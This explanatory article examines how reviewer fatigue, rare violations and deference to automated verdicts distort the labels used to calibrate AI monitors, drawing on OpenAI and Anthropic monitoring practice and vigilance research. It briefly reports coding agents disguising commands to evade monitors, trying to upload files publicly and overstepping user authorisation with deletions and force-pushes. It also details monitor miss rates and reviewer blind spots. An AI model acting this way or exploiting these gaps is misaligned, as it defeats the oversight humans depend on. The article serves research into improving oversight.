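# How reviewer fatigue and deference to automated verdicts corrupt the labels used to calibrate AI monitors

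## How human labels are used to calibrate an AI monitor

AI monitors are models that read the behaviour of other AI systems and flag what looks harmful. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run them over the work of their AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own by writing code, running commands and operating other software. Agents produce far more material than people could read. To measure how good a monitor is and decide how suspicious a case should look before it raises an alarm, a developer needs some cases whose right answers come from another source, usually a person. Human reviewers tire, overlook rare events and lean towards a verdict they have already seen. Their mistakes are then recorded as correct answers, which distorts the monitor's published accuracy and its alarm threshold.

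### From transcript to calibration set

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's log of internal incidents. A user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

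Suppose a monitor reads the transcript of that session, which contains the user's messages, the agent's commands and perhaps the agent's written reasoning. The monitor returns a score of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is above the developer's threshold of 0.6, so the verdict is "violation" and the transcript goes into a review queue. A reviewer works out what the agent did and what the user had allowed, then records an answer, which is the label. The developer stores the label and the monitor's score as one row of the calibration set, the labelled cases the developer uses to evaluate the monitor.

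*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes a workflow that runs in the same order. "Offline" means that the monitor examines actions after the agent has taken them. Human reviewers also choose the response to an incident, so the label is partly a by-product of that work.

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly use coding agents. The developers had difficulty reviewing code that agents had written, and some of their shortcuts were risky, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. They were overseeing their own agents on their own projects, and someone who labels a stranger's transcript for a monitor probably knows less about the task.

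Most methods for scoring a model against human labels treat those labels as the truth. A monitor is a type of judge, a language model that grades or classifies outputs, and its task is to find violations. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that if the human labels contain errors, a judge's measured error rates describe its agreement with the annotator, which may differ from its agreement with the facts.

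### The basic accuracy measures

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 transcripts, 200 contain violations, so the prevalence, or share of transcripts with violations, is 2%. The monitor flags 70% of the transcripts with violations, which is its sensitivity, or recall. It passes 97% of the harmless transcripts, which is its specificity.

| | Real violation | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags | 140 | 294 | 434 |
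| Monitor passes | 60 | 9,506 | 9,566 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, here 140 out of 434, or 32%. Two flags in three are false alarms, although the monitor errs on only 3% of harmless transcripts, because harmless transcripts outnumber violations by 49 to 1. Writing *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *π* for prevalence, the general formula is:

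precision = *sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *π*))

Sensitivity and specificity measure how the monitor handles violations and non-violations separately, while precision also depends on how common violations are. If violations made up 10% of the transcripts, the same monitor would have a precision of 72%. At one violation in 1,000, its precision would fall to about 2%. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is close to useless when violations are rare. At a violation rate of 2%, this monitor is right 96.5% of the time, while a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 98% of the time.

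Estimating precision and sensitivity requires different labels. A reviewer can measure precision by labeling all 434 flagged transcripts. Those transcripts don't include the 60 violations the monitor missed, so estimating sensitivity also requires labels on transcripts the monitor passed. Violations are rare among these, and a random sample of 1,000 would contain about six.

### What developers do with the labels

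One use of human labels is to set the monitor's threshold. A low threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms, and the labels make it possible to count both. *ObjexMT* (2025), a benchmark on which models try to extract the objective behind a multi-turn jailbreak (a conversation designed to get round a model's safeguards), set a threshold this way. A judge scored similarity from 0 to 1, and people labelled 300 of the items. *ObjexMT* tried thresholds across the range and kept the one with the highest F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only when both are. That threshold was 0.66, with a precision of 0.824, a recall of 0.970 and an F1 of 0.891. *ObjexMT* then used this fixed threshold to decide what counted as correct in its later results, so any mistake in the 300 labels could affect all of them. The reported F1 is also likely to be slightly too high, because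 it was measured on the same items used to choose the threshold.

Developers also use labels to estimate a monitor's error rates at a threshold they have already chosen. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes the standard procedure. People and the judge both assess every case in the calibration set. The share of human-labelled positives that the judge also calls positive estimates its sensitivity, and the share of human-labelled negatives that it also calls negative estimates its specificity. On unlabelled traffic, a developer sees only the flag rate and needs both estimates to interpret it. In the example, the flag rate is 4.3%, more than twice the true prevalence.

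These estimates can be based on very few cases. A random sample of 500 transcripts would contain about ten violations, so one more catch or miss by the monitor would change the estimated sensitivity by about ten percentage points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that evaluations with model judges usually give a single figure without a confidence interval.

OpenAI and Anthropic get around the shortage with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain a harmful action, so the correct label is known from the start. GovAI adds that the attacks must resemble what a misaligned model would really do. It also points out that Anthropic reports how often monitors flag the synthetic attacks, but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person.

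Finally, if a monitor outputs probabilities rather than only yes or no, labels can show whether those probabilities match observed frequencies. This property is also called "calibration". About 80% of the transcripts to which a monitor assigns a probability of 0.8 should be violations. Suppose the monitor assigned the 434 flagged transcripts an average probability of 0.6. It would be predicting about 260 violations when there were actually 140, and the developer would have to scale the scores down before using them to estimate risk. A monitor can rank cases well and have a sensible threshold even when its probabilities are far off.

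### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI reported that it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic with GPT-5.4 Thinking, then among its most powerful models. Most of the unmonitored 0.1% came from bespoke or local set-ups. The monitor received the full conversation, including what the agent saw, the tools it called and its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). OpenAI also ran other monitors, some of them older models, over the same sessions. More severe cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes. OpenAI found, among other behaviours, agents that encoded commands to get past monitors or tried to upload files to the public internet. It had not yet seen sabotage or scheming.

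People review only a small share of cases. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) infer from OpenAI's figures that between one and ten in every 100,000 coding sessions were escalated for review. Anthropic's internal monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other models filter and summarise these, and people read about 50. At that ratio, the 434 flags in the example would yield less than one human label.

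Once a case reaches a person, the response can be quick. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, though the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the human reviewers at either company, so the reviewers' accuracy is unknown. OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not evaluate its summarisation and human review steps extensively. There is also little evidence of how sensitive the monitor is. OpenAI reports that it flagged every transcript that employees had independently reported but, as GovAI observes, outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases.

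### The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran commands or modified files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic suspected that many users had stopped reading them. Auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, passes the decision to a classifier, in effect a monitor that checks actions before the agent takes them. By November 2026, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

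The classifier does not check file edits inside the project folder or tools that only read files. It checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, a slower second stage examines the same input and reasons step by step before deciding. Both stages receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve an action.

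Anthropic tested the pipeline on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real "overeager" actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The full pipeline has a sensitivity of 83% on those 52 actions and a specificity of 99.6% on ordinary traffic. The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the fast filter had caught. Anthropic doesn't report precision, and it can't be calculated from the table, which leaves out how common dangerous actions are in real use. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, 10,000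 calls would produce about eight correct blocks and 40 false ones, a precision of 17%.

The 17% miss rate is about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Anthropic tuned the fast filter on this set, which makes it a weaker test of that stage than a fresh set would be. The fast filter's 6.6% is not a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs.

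A false positive rate has to be measured on harmless calls, and Anthropic does not disclose who determined that the 10,000 real calls were harmless, or how. It may have assumed that ordinary employee traffic was harmless, in which case any justified block would count as a false alarm. If people instead checked the blocked calls, the rate depends on how readily they accepted the classifier's decisions. The 0.4% figure is based on only about 40 blocks, so changing a few labels would noticeably change the rate. It is also unclear whether the 10,000 include calls that would have skipped the classifier anyway.

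Some of the later evidence for auto mode uses no human labels. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares real sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Any errors the grading model made would affect those percentages, and Anthropic does not report how often the model agreed with people.

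### When the reviewer sees the verdict

Some labelling set-ups ask reviewers whether they agree with an automated verdict. *GRID* (2026), a system that builds knowledge graphs from computer security texts, used this method to check a judge that marks the system's output as right or wrong. Three reviewers went through 378 of the judge's decisions and clicked to agree or disagree with each one. The human label was the judge's verdict if the reviewer agreed and the opposite verdict if not. Reviewers agreed with the judge 86% of the time. This may well reflect a good judge, but a reviewer who clicked "agree" on everything would have produced a score of 100%, so the agreement rate alone cannot show whether the judge was accurate or the reviewers deferred to it.

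*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) used the opposite arrangement. Its classifier sorted the written instructions that people give Claude Code, including by whether one of the tool's built-in controls could enforce a given security rule. Two annotators labelled 180 items without seeing the classifier's answers or each other's, then settled their differences to produce the labels used to score the classifier. The classifier found every rule that had a matching control, but its precision on this question was only 0.35. It tended to report a match when a control could block the command or file path in a rule but could not express the rule's condition. These near-matches look plausible at first, so reviewers who had started from the classifier's answer might have accepted more of them.

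Company practice is mostly closer to *GRID*. A newer OpenAI monitor, built for models that work unattended for long periods, pauses a suspicious session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) does not specify what the alert contains, but the user knows the verdict from the pause alone. Similarly, reviewers working through a queue of only flagged cases know that the monitor flagged each one, even if the developer hides the score and explanation. With the old permission prompts in Claude Code, by contrast, the user decided whether to allow a command without seeing a classifier's verdict. In auto mode the classifier decides alone, and a person normally comes in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

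### Four sources of disagreement with the truth

Labels go wrong for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

Random error comes from slips, such as a misread command or a wrong click. It is unrelated to the monitor's verdict or the time of day, and a second reader will usually catch it.

Other errors grow with workload. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers suggests that the same transcript may get one label at the start of a shift and another after several hours of false alarms. A second reader helps less with these errors if their queue is just as long.

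Reviewers also introduce errors when they accept a wrong verdict from the monitor, because the label then repeats the mistake it should have exposed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows how to recover a judge's true error rates from imperfect labels when the human error rates are known. This common statistical correction fails when reviewers copy the judge, because it requires the judge and the human to err independently of each other once the true answer is fixed.

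Careful reviewers may also reasonably disagree about what counts as a violation. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. Anthropic counts the classifier's approval as an error, though some programmers would probably say that the request covered the force-push. The developer has to settle such cases by writing a rule about what consent covers, because giving reviewers more time or rest will not resolve them. Labels from before and after that rule may not be comparable.

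## How detection falls with time on task and with the rarity of violations

People who watch for occasional targets detect a smaller share of them as the watch goes on, a decline that psychologists call the vigilance decrement. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even early in a session. A reviewer who spends hours on mostly harmless transcripts works under both conditions, although most experiments have studied them separately.

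### Mackworth's clock experiments

In 1948, Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of how detection declines with time on task. Subjects watched a pointer move round a clock face in regular steps and responded to its occasional double steps. Detection had fallen noticeably after the first half hour, and Mackworth later found the same decline when people listened for sounds.

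*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, reproduces results from three laboratories that each presented about 30 targets an hour. In one, the detection rate fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it fell from around 70% to slightly above 50%, over 80 minutes in one and two hours in the other.

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call, or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline in people's detection. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by H. M. Jenkins, 30-second pauses every five minutes also made the decline much smaller. Instructions to concentrate are therefore unlikely to help a labelling team much, though shorter shifts might. Feedback is harder to arrange because a developer usually doesn't know which transcripts contain violations, whereas Mackworth knew when the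 pointer had jumped.

### Signal detection theory

A reviewer who catches fewer violations may have become worse at recognising them or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It assumes that every case gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. Violations look more suspicious than other cases on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer labels a case a violation when the impression passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

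Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate is the share of violations that the reviewer labels as violations, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the reviewer labels as violations. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

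*c* = −[*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)] / 2

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means the reviewer is guessing, and higher values mean better discrimination. A positive *c* means the reviewer leans towards "harmless", and a negative *c* towards "violation". Psychologists often call *d′* "sensitivity", which is confusing here because a monitor's sensitivity is its hit rate.

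Suppose a rested reviewer labels the 434 transcripts that the example monitor flagged, of which 140 are real violations and 294 are harmless. The reviewer's hit rate is 80% and the false alarm rate is 10%. Then *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.10) is −1.28, so *d′* is 2.12 and *c* is 0.22. Later in the shift, the hit rate drops to 60%. The table shows how the labels change if the drop comes entirely from a stricter criterion, entirely from worse discrimination, or entirely from lapses of attention, in which the reviewer passes a case without taking in any of it.

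| Reviewer's state | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* | *c* | Violations labelled correctly | Harmless cases labelled as violations | Total "violation" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 112 | 29 | 141 |
| Stricter criterion | 60% | 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 | 84 | 9 | 93 |
| Worse discrimination | 60% | 24% | 0.95 | 0.22 | 84 | 72 | 156 |
| Lapses on a quarter of cases | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 | 84 | 22 | 106 |

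The tired reviewer misses 56 of the 140 violations in every case, but the total number of "violation" labels can rise or fall. A developer who tracked only that total might mistake worse discrimination for greater vigilance. The rested reviewer's total of 141 is close to the true 140 only because 29 false alarms offset 28 misses.

The last row also shows why lapses are hard to identify. This reviewer pays no attention to a quarter of the cases and judges the rest as well as before, but the formulas give a lower *d′* and a stricter criterion.

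### What changes during a long watch

Researchers have disagreed about the cause of the decrement since they began applying signal detection theory to it. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers became stricter during a watch while *d′* held steady. The same year Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor reported that *d′* fell. In the late 1970s Raja Parasuraman tried to reconcile these findings by proposing that *d′* falls only when events come quickly, at intervals of about 2.5 seconds or less, and the observer must compare each one with a standard held in memory. In his own listening experiment, hits and false alarms both declined under all four combinations of speed and task, which suggests that observers became stricter in all of them.

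See and colleagues (1995) pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that *d′* fell in the great majority of them, across a much wider range of tasks than Parasuraman's rule predicted. For two decades this was the main evidence that people get worse at telling targets from non-targets as a task goes on.

Thomson and colleagues (2016) objected that many of these losses could be artefacts of easy tasks with almost no false alarms. Suppose an observer's hit rate falls from 80% early in a session to 60% late in it, with no false alarms on 100 harmless cases at either point. Because *d′* can't be calculated from a rate of zero, researchers often count half a false alarm instead, which here gives a rate of 0.5%. The calculated *d′* drops from 3.42 to 2.83. But the observer may only have become less willing to report a signal. If the true *d′* was 3.8 throughout, the real false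 alarm rate would have fallen from about 0.15% to 0.02%, and a test with 100 harmless cases would probably have shown zero both times. *Beyond detection rate* (2025), a short introduction to signal detection theory for vigilance researchers, makes the same criticism and recommends tasks that produce more false alarms.

To test their objection, Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out words for four-legged animals. Most of the other words named ordinary objects, but one group of participants also saw lures, the names of animals without four legs, which drew enough false alarms to measure. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, people had become less willing over time to call a word a target but were no worse at telling the two apart. Fraulini and colleagues replied in 2017 that the argument had theoretical and methodological problems, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees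 that it overlooked large parts of the earlier research.

Plotting how often people report a signal at each level of signal strength avoids some of the trouble with false alarms. McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, plotted these curves for 99 young adults and compared the first and last blocks of the task. A stricter criterion shifts the curve sideways, poorer discrimination makes it less steep, and lapses lower its top end, because an inattentive person misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani found all three changes. Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, applied the method to data from 553 people on another task and found a stricter criterion and more lapses, but no loss of discrimination. They suggested that McCarley and Yamani's participants had been forgetting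 the standard they had to compare signals with.

A stricter criterion has the strongest evidence, since it appears in nearly all of this work, and lapses are a likely second cause. Whether discrimination also declines probably depends on the task. A long shift should therefore mostly produce missed violations, with relatively few extra false positives. If a missed violation came from a queue of flagged cases, the developer records it as a false alarm by the monitor.

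The two more likely causes corrupt different labels. A reviewer who has become stricter about what counts as a violation misses borderline cases but still catches blatant ones. When a reviewer's attention lapses, even an agent openly uploading a password file can get through, so the severity of a violation protects against mislabeling less than one might expect.

Signal detection theory describes the stricter criterion but doesn't explain why people adopt it. A. Craig's 1978 analysis of 30 published studies supported one explanation, which is that people begin a session by overestimating how common targets are, then learn the real frequency and say "yes" less often to match it. On this account, some of the decline in detection that looks like fatigue is a response to how rare targets are.

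### Why people miss rare targets

Rarity affects detection even when people haven't been watching for long. In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks, one of which was sometimes slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disk varied between groups from 2% to 36%. Groups with a higher share made more hits and more false alarms, as they would if they had a looser criterion for reporting a larger disk.

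In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for tools, a task closer to airport screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Researchers now call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

A common explanation is that when targets are rare, searchers demand more evidence before they identify something as a target, and they give up sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes eye-tracking experiments that support the second part, in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. Some misses are also motor errors. Someone who has pressed "absent" many times in a row may press it again too quickly, and people who could correct their last answer caught mistakes of this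 kind.

Training doesn't remove the effect. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a study in which Wolfe and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners on five sets of bags. Banned objects were scarce in the first three sets, common in the fourth and scarce again in the fifth. The screeners did better in the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth. They evidently had the skill to find more of the objects in the earlier sets.

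The effect can be much larger for particular kinds of target. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed about 200 million searches from a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage for any of 78 illegal items. According to *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Detection closely followed the logarithm of frequency, so each tenfold drop in frequency lowered detection by roughly the same number of percentage points. The players had little to lose from a miss, so the absolute rates may not apply to paid reviewers. Some rare items may also have been harder to recognise for other reasons.

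The pattern is still worrying for AI monitoring, because violations also come in common and rare kinds. A reviewer may see agents exceed their permissions every day, but see one disguise a command to evade a monitor only once in several months. Even if violations overall are fairly common in the queue, the reviewer could be poor at spotting disguised commands.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, provides the best overall estimate. Each comparison was between a condition where 1% to 30% of trials had targets and one where 40% to 60% did. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), a very large effect, and caused no reliable change in *d′*. The true effect may be smaller. The largest studies found the smallest shifts, which can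 be a sign that small studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons reported enough data to be included. Most of the low-prevalence conditions had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, and few had them in less than 1%.

In the running example, violations are rarer among the transcripts the monitor passed (0.6%) than among those it flagged (32%), so reviewers will probably require stronger evidence to label a passed transcript a violation. If they missed 30% of violations, as in the 2005 experiment, they would miss about two of the six violations in a sample of 1,000 passed transcripts. The developer would count those two as correct passes and overestimate the monitor's sensitivity.

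### When rarity makes people see more violations

When something becomes rare, people can also start to see it in cases they would previously have ruled out. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones less common for some of the students, who began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Warning people that blue dots would become rarer didn't prevent this. Neither did asking them to be consistent, even when the researchers paid them for it.

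One of the seven studies asked participants to judge written material, a task much closer to a reviewer's. They played members of an ethics board and decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed experiments. When clearly unethical proposals became rarer, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Levari and colleagues attribute the shift to participants comparing each proposal with those they had recently seen, so that an ambiguous proposal looked worse among harmless ones than among clearly unethical ones.

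Something similar could easily happen to violation labels over months or years. As a developer's agents improve, serious violations become less common, and reviewers may start to flag minor oversteps that they would once have ignored. The number of recorded violations could then stay level while the agents' behaviour improved. An unchanged monitor would also appear to miss more violations, because reviewers would be counting cases that fell outside the earlier standard.

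The effect of rarity seems to depend partly on whether people learn if their answers were right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) repeated the dot experiment with 51 people, each of whom did it once with feedback after every answer and once without. As the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10%, people became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and looser when they didn't. Their *d′* barely changed in either condition.

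Lyu and colleagues suggest that people try to correct for different things with and without feedback. Without it, they can notice only that they keep answering "no", which may make them suspect that they are missing targets. Feedback shows them that most of their remaining errors are false alarms, so they answer "yes" less often.

Later experiments partly support this. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, people searched for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 80% or 20% of trials. The 106 people who received feedback missed more Ts when these were rare. Among the 98 people without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe used images of blood cells, including abnormal "blast" cells, which can indicate leukaemia. When blast cells dropped from 50% to 20% of the images, both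 novices and medical professionals became stricter about calling a cell a blast if they were given feedback, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group changed reliably. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a similar pattern for skin lesions in a large online experiment, with at most a weak loosening without feedback.

The shift toward a stricter criterion is thus better established than the shift toward a looser one. The meta-analysis also casts some doubt on the idea that feedback determines the direction of the shift. In visual search, feedback after each trial made the criterion stricter by a further 0.97 standard deviations. Since the overall average shift was 1.8, experiments without feedback must still have found a stricter criterion on average, by perhaps 0.8 standard deviations or more.

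### Which effect reviewers are likely to show

Reviewers of AI transcripts seldom learn whether their verdicts were right. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a paper on security professionals who check identity documents, notes that real screening cannot provide feedback on every decision, because nobody would need a human screener if the right answer were already known. On its own, the lack of feedback suggests that reviewers will keep a steady standard or gradually widen it.

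But reviewers usually know that violations are rare, and this knowledge can make them less willing to report one, even without feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an earlier experiment in which telling people the prevalence of blast cells was enough to produce the low-prevalence effect. In their own experiment, professionals who began without feedback leaned towards "normal" from the start, with a *c* of 0.37 against 0.04 for novices, although half the images showed blast cells. The professionals may have brought this caution from their everyday work, where they expect few blast cells.

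The little feedback reviewers get is probably lopsided, because an engineer whose session is wrongly labelled a violation may well complain, while a real violation that a reviewer passes may never come to light. In experiments, people given exaggerated feedback about their misses became more willing to report a target, so complaints about false alarms would plausibly make reviewers less willing to flag a violation. Feedback from training may matter too. People who practised with rare targets and feedback were still reluctant to report targets in the next block, even after the feedback stopped.

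Most likely, both effects occur, but in different kinds of cases. Concept widening is strongest when the category is vague, such as "unethical" or "blue". In monitoring, this applies to questions of consent, such as whether a request to clean up old branches covered those on the shared server. The low-prevalence effect is a greater threat when the rule is clear but the evidence is easy to overlook, such as a single disguised command in a long session. The same reviewer could therefore label too many ambiguous cases as violations and also miss hidden violations. These errors might cancel out in the total number of violations, but the wrong labels would remain in the calibration set.

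When violations are rare, even a slight widening of what reviewers count as a violation matters. In the sample of 1,000 passed transcripts, a reviewer who mislabelled 1% of the harmless ones would add about ten false violations to the six real ones.

### Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which people approved or refused a coding agent's requests to run commands. This task is much closer to overseeing AI than spotting dots or screening luggage. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers understood to be a coding study, and they worked in a special test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was of interest.

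Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 16% from sampling error alone. Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not decline as sessions went on.

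The overall miss rate is far above the 30% in the 2005 search experiment, and fatigue can hardly explain it, because the rate was already 83% early in the session. Many testers may never have read the prompts closely. Some may not have recognised the danger, and Anthropic does not report checking whether testers could identify such commands when asked directly.

The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with both the vigilance decrement and the low-prevalence effect. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts is more tired and has also learned that dangerous ones are rare. The experiment can't separate the two effects because each tester saw only one dangerous command. An experiment that varied both the number of dangerous commands and the length of the session could separate them.

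It is also unclear whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. The 17% and 5% figures come from different people, since nobody was tested twice. If the vendor chose it randomly, the two groups should be similar. If it depended on how the session unfolded, testers who approved everything without reading may have got through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any individual. Anthropic doesn't give the group sizes either. If the later group had 200 testers, 5% would be ten people.

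The lack of a false alarm rate is a more serious gap, because nobody can calculate *d′* or *c* without knowing how often testers blocked harmless commands. Suppose they blocked 3% of harmless commands early in the session, when their hit rate was 17%. Their *d′* would then be 0.93. If they still blocked 3% later, when the hit rate was 5%, *d′* would have fallen to 0.24, meaning they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. If they blocked only 0.5% later, *d′* would be unchanged, and the whole decline in hit rate would come from greater reluctance to block anything. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the testers' responses to the ordinary prompts.

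The setting could bias the result in either direction. The testers were not protecting their own code and may have assumed, correctly, that nothing bad could happen in a test environment, so a developer with a real database to lose might take more care. But the testers also knew they were being assessed, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It designed the classifier that performed better, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default for several plans. A vendor recorded the decisions, which is some safeguard, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence. Even so, correcting for modest biases would be unlikely to raise the detection rate from 13.6% to a good level.

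Anthropic supplements the experiment with data from ordinary use of Claude Code, where users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. The approval rate is limited evidence of inattention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were acceptable. Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design.

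By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt. Most of these rules were very broad. 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed a programming language such as Python to run freely, which in practice permits nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. These users had decided that the prompts weren't worth answering. Reviewers who can't turn off a labelling queue can do much the same thing by passing every case after a glance.

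### From clocks and X-rays to transcripts

Most of this research concerns brief visual or auditory signals, whereas a transcript stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same contrast between classic vigilance tasks, where the signal vanishes, and medical screening, where the image remains until the reader moves on. The difference could be important because a reviewer who looks away for ten seconds can still read what they missed. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline over a watch when signals persist.

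Reviewers can still stop reading too early. The low-prevalence effect appears even when people can study luggage and medical images for as long as they like, partly because they end the search sooner when targets are rare. A long transcript gives reviewers even more opportunity to do this. They might read the user's request and the agent's closing summary but skim the 300 commands in between. A violation among those commands is rare both because few transcripts contain one and because almost every line in those that do is harmless.

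Transcript review also differs in pace. Parasuraman's rule predicts a loss of discrimination only when events arrive every few seconds, whereas a transcript can take several minutes. If the rule holds here, the main concerns are the stricter criterion and lapses. But the analysis by See and colleagues suggests that a slow pace may protect less when people compare words or symbols with a remembered standard, which is roughly what reviewers do when they apply a written policy. Their estimates covered rates of about 5 to 60 events a minute, so even the slowest tasks were much faster than transcript review.

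The experiments with written material used short items: single words in Thomson and colleagues' study, brief research proposals in Levari and colleagues', and individual commands in Anthropic's. They make it likely that rarity and repetition affect judgements about text as well as pictures, but they don't establish how large the effects are for a reviewer who must follow an agent's actions over hundreds of steps and work out what the user had permitted. That task is harder, which could mean more misses at every stage of a shift. It is also more varied than watching a clock, which might help reviewers stay alert. A developer could measure these effects in its own team by assigning transcripts to early and late positions at random and recording the order in which each reviewer labels them. If the share labelled as violations then differed between the start and end of a shift, differences between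 the transcripts could not be the reason.

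## Why reviewers accept a wrong automated verdict

Fatigue and rarity cause errors whether or not the reviewer knows the monitor's verdict. Seeing the verdict adds another source of error, automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence that it is wrong. A reviewer makes a commission error by confirming a false alarm because the monitor raised it, and an omission error by passing a violation because the monitor did not flag it. Commission errors turn the monitor's false alarms into apparent catches and omission errors hide its misses, so both make the monitor look better than it is.

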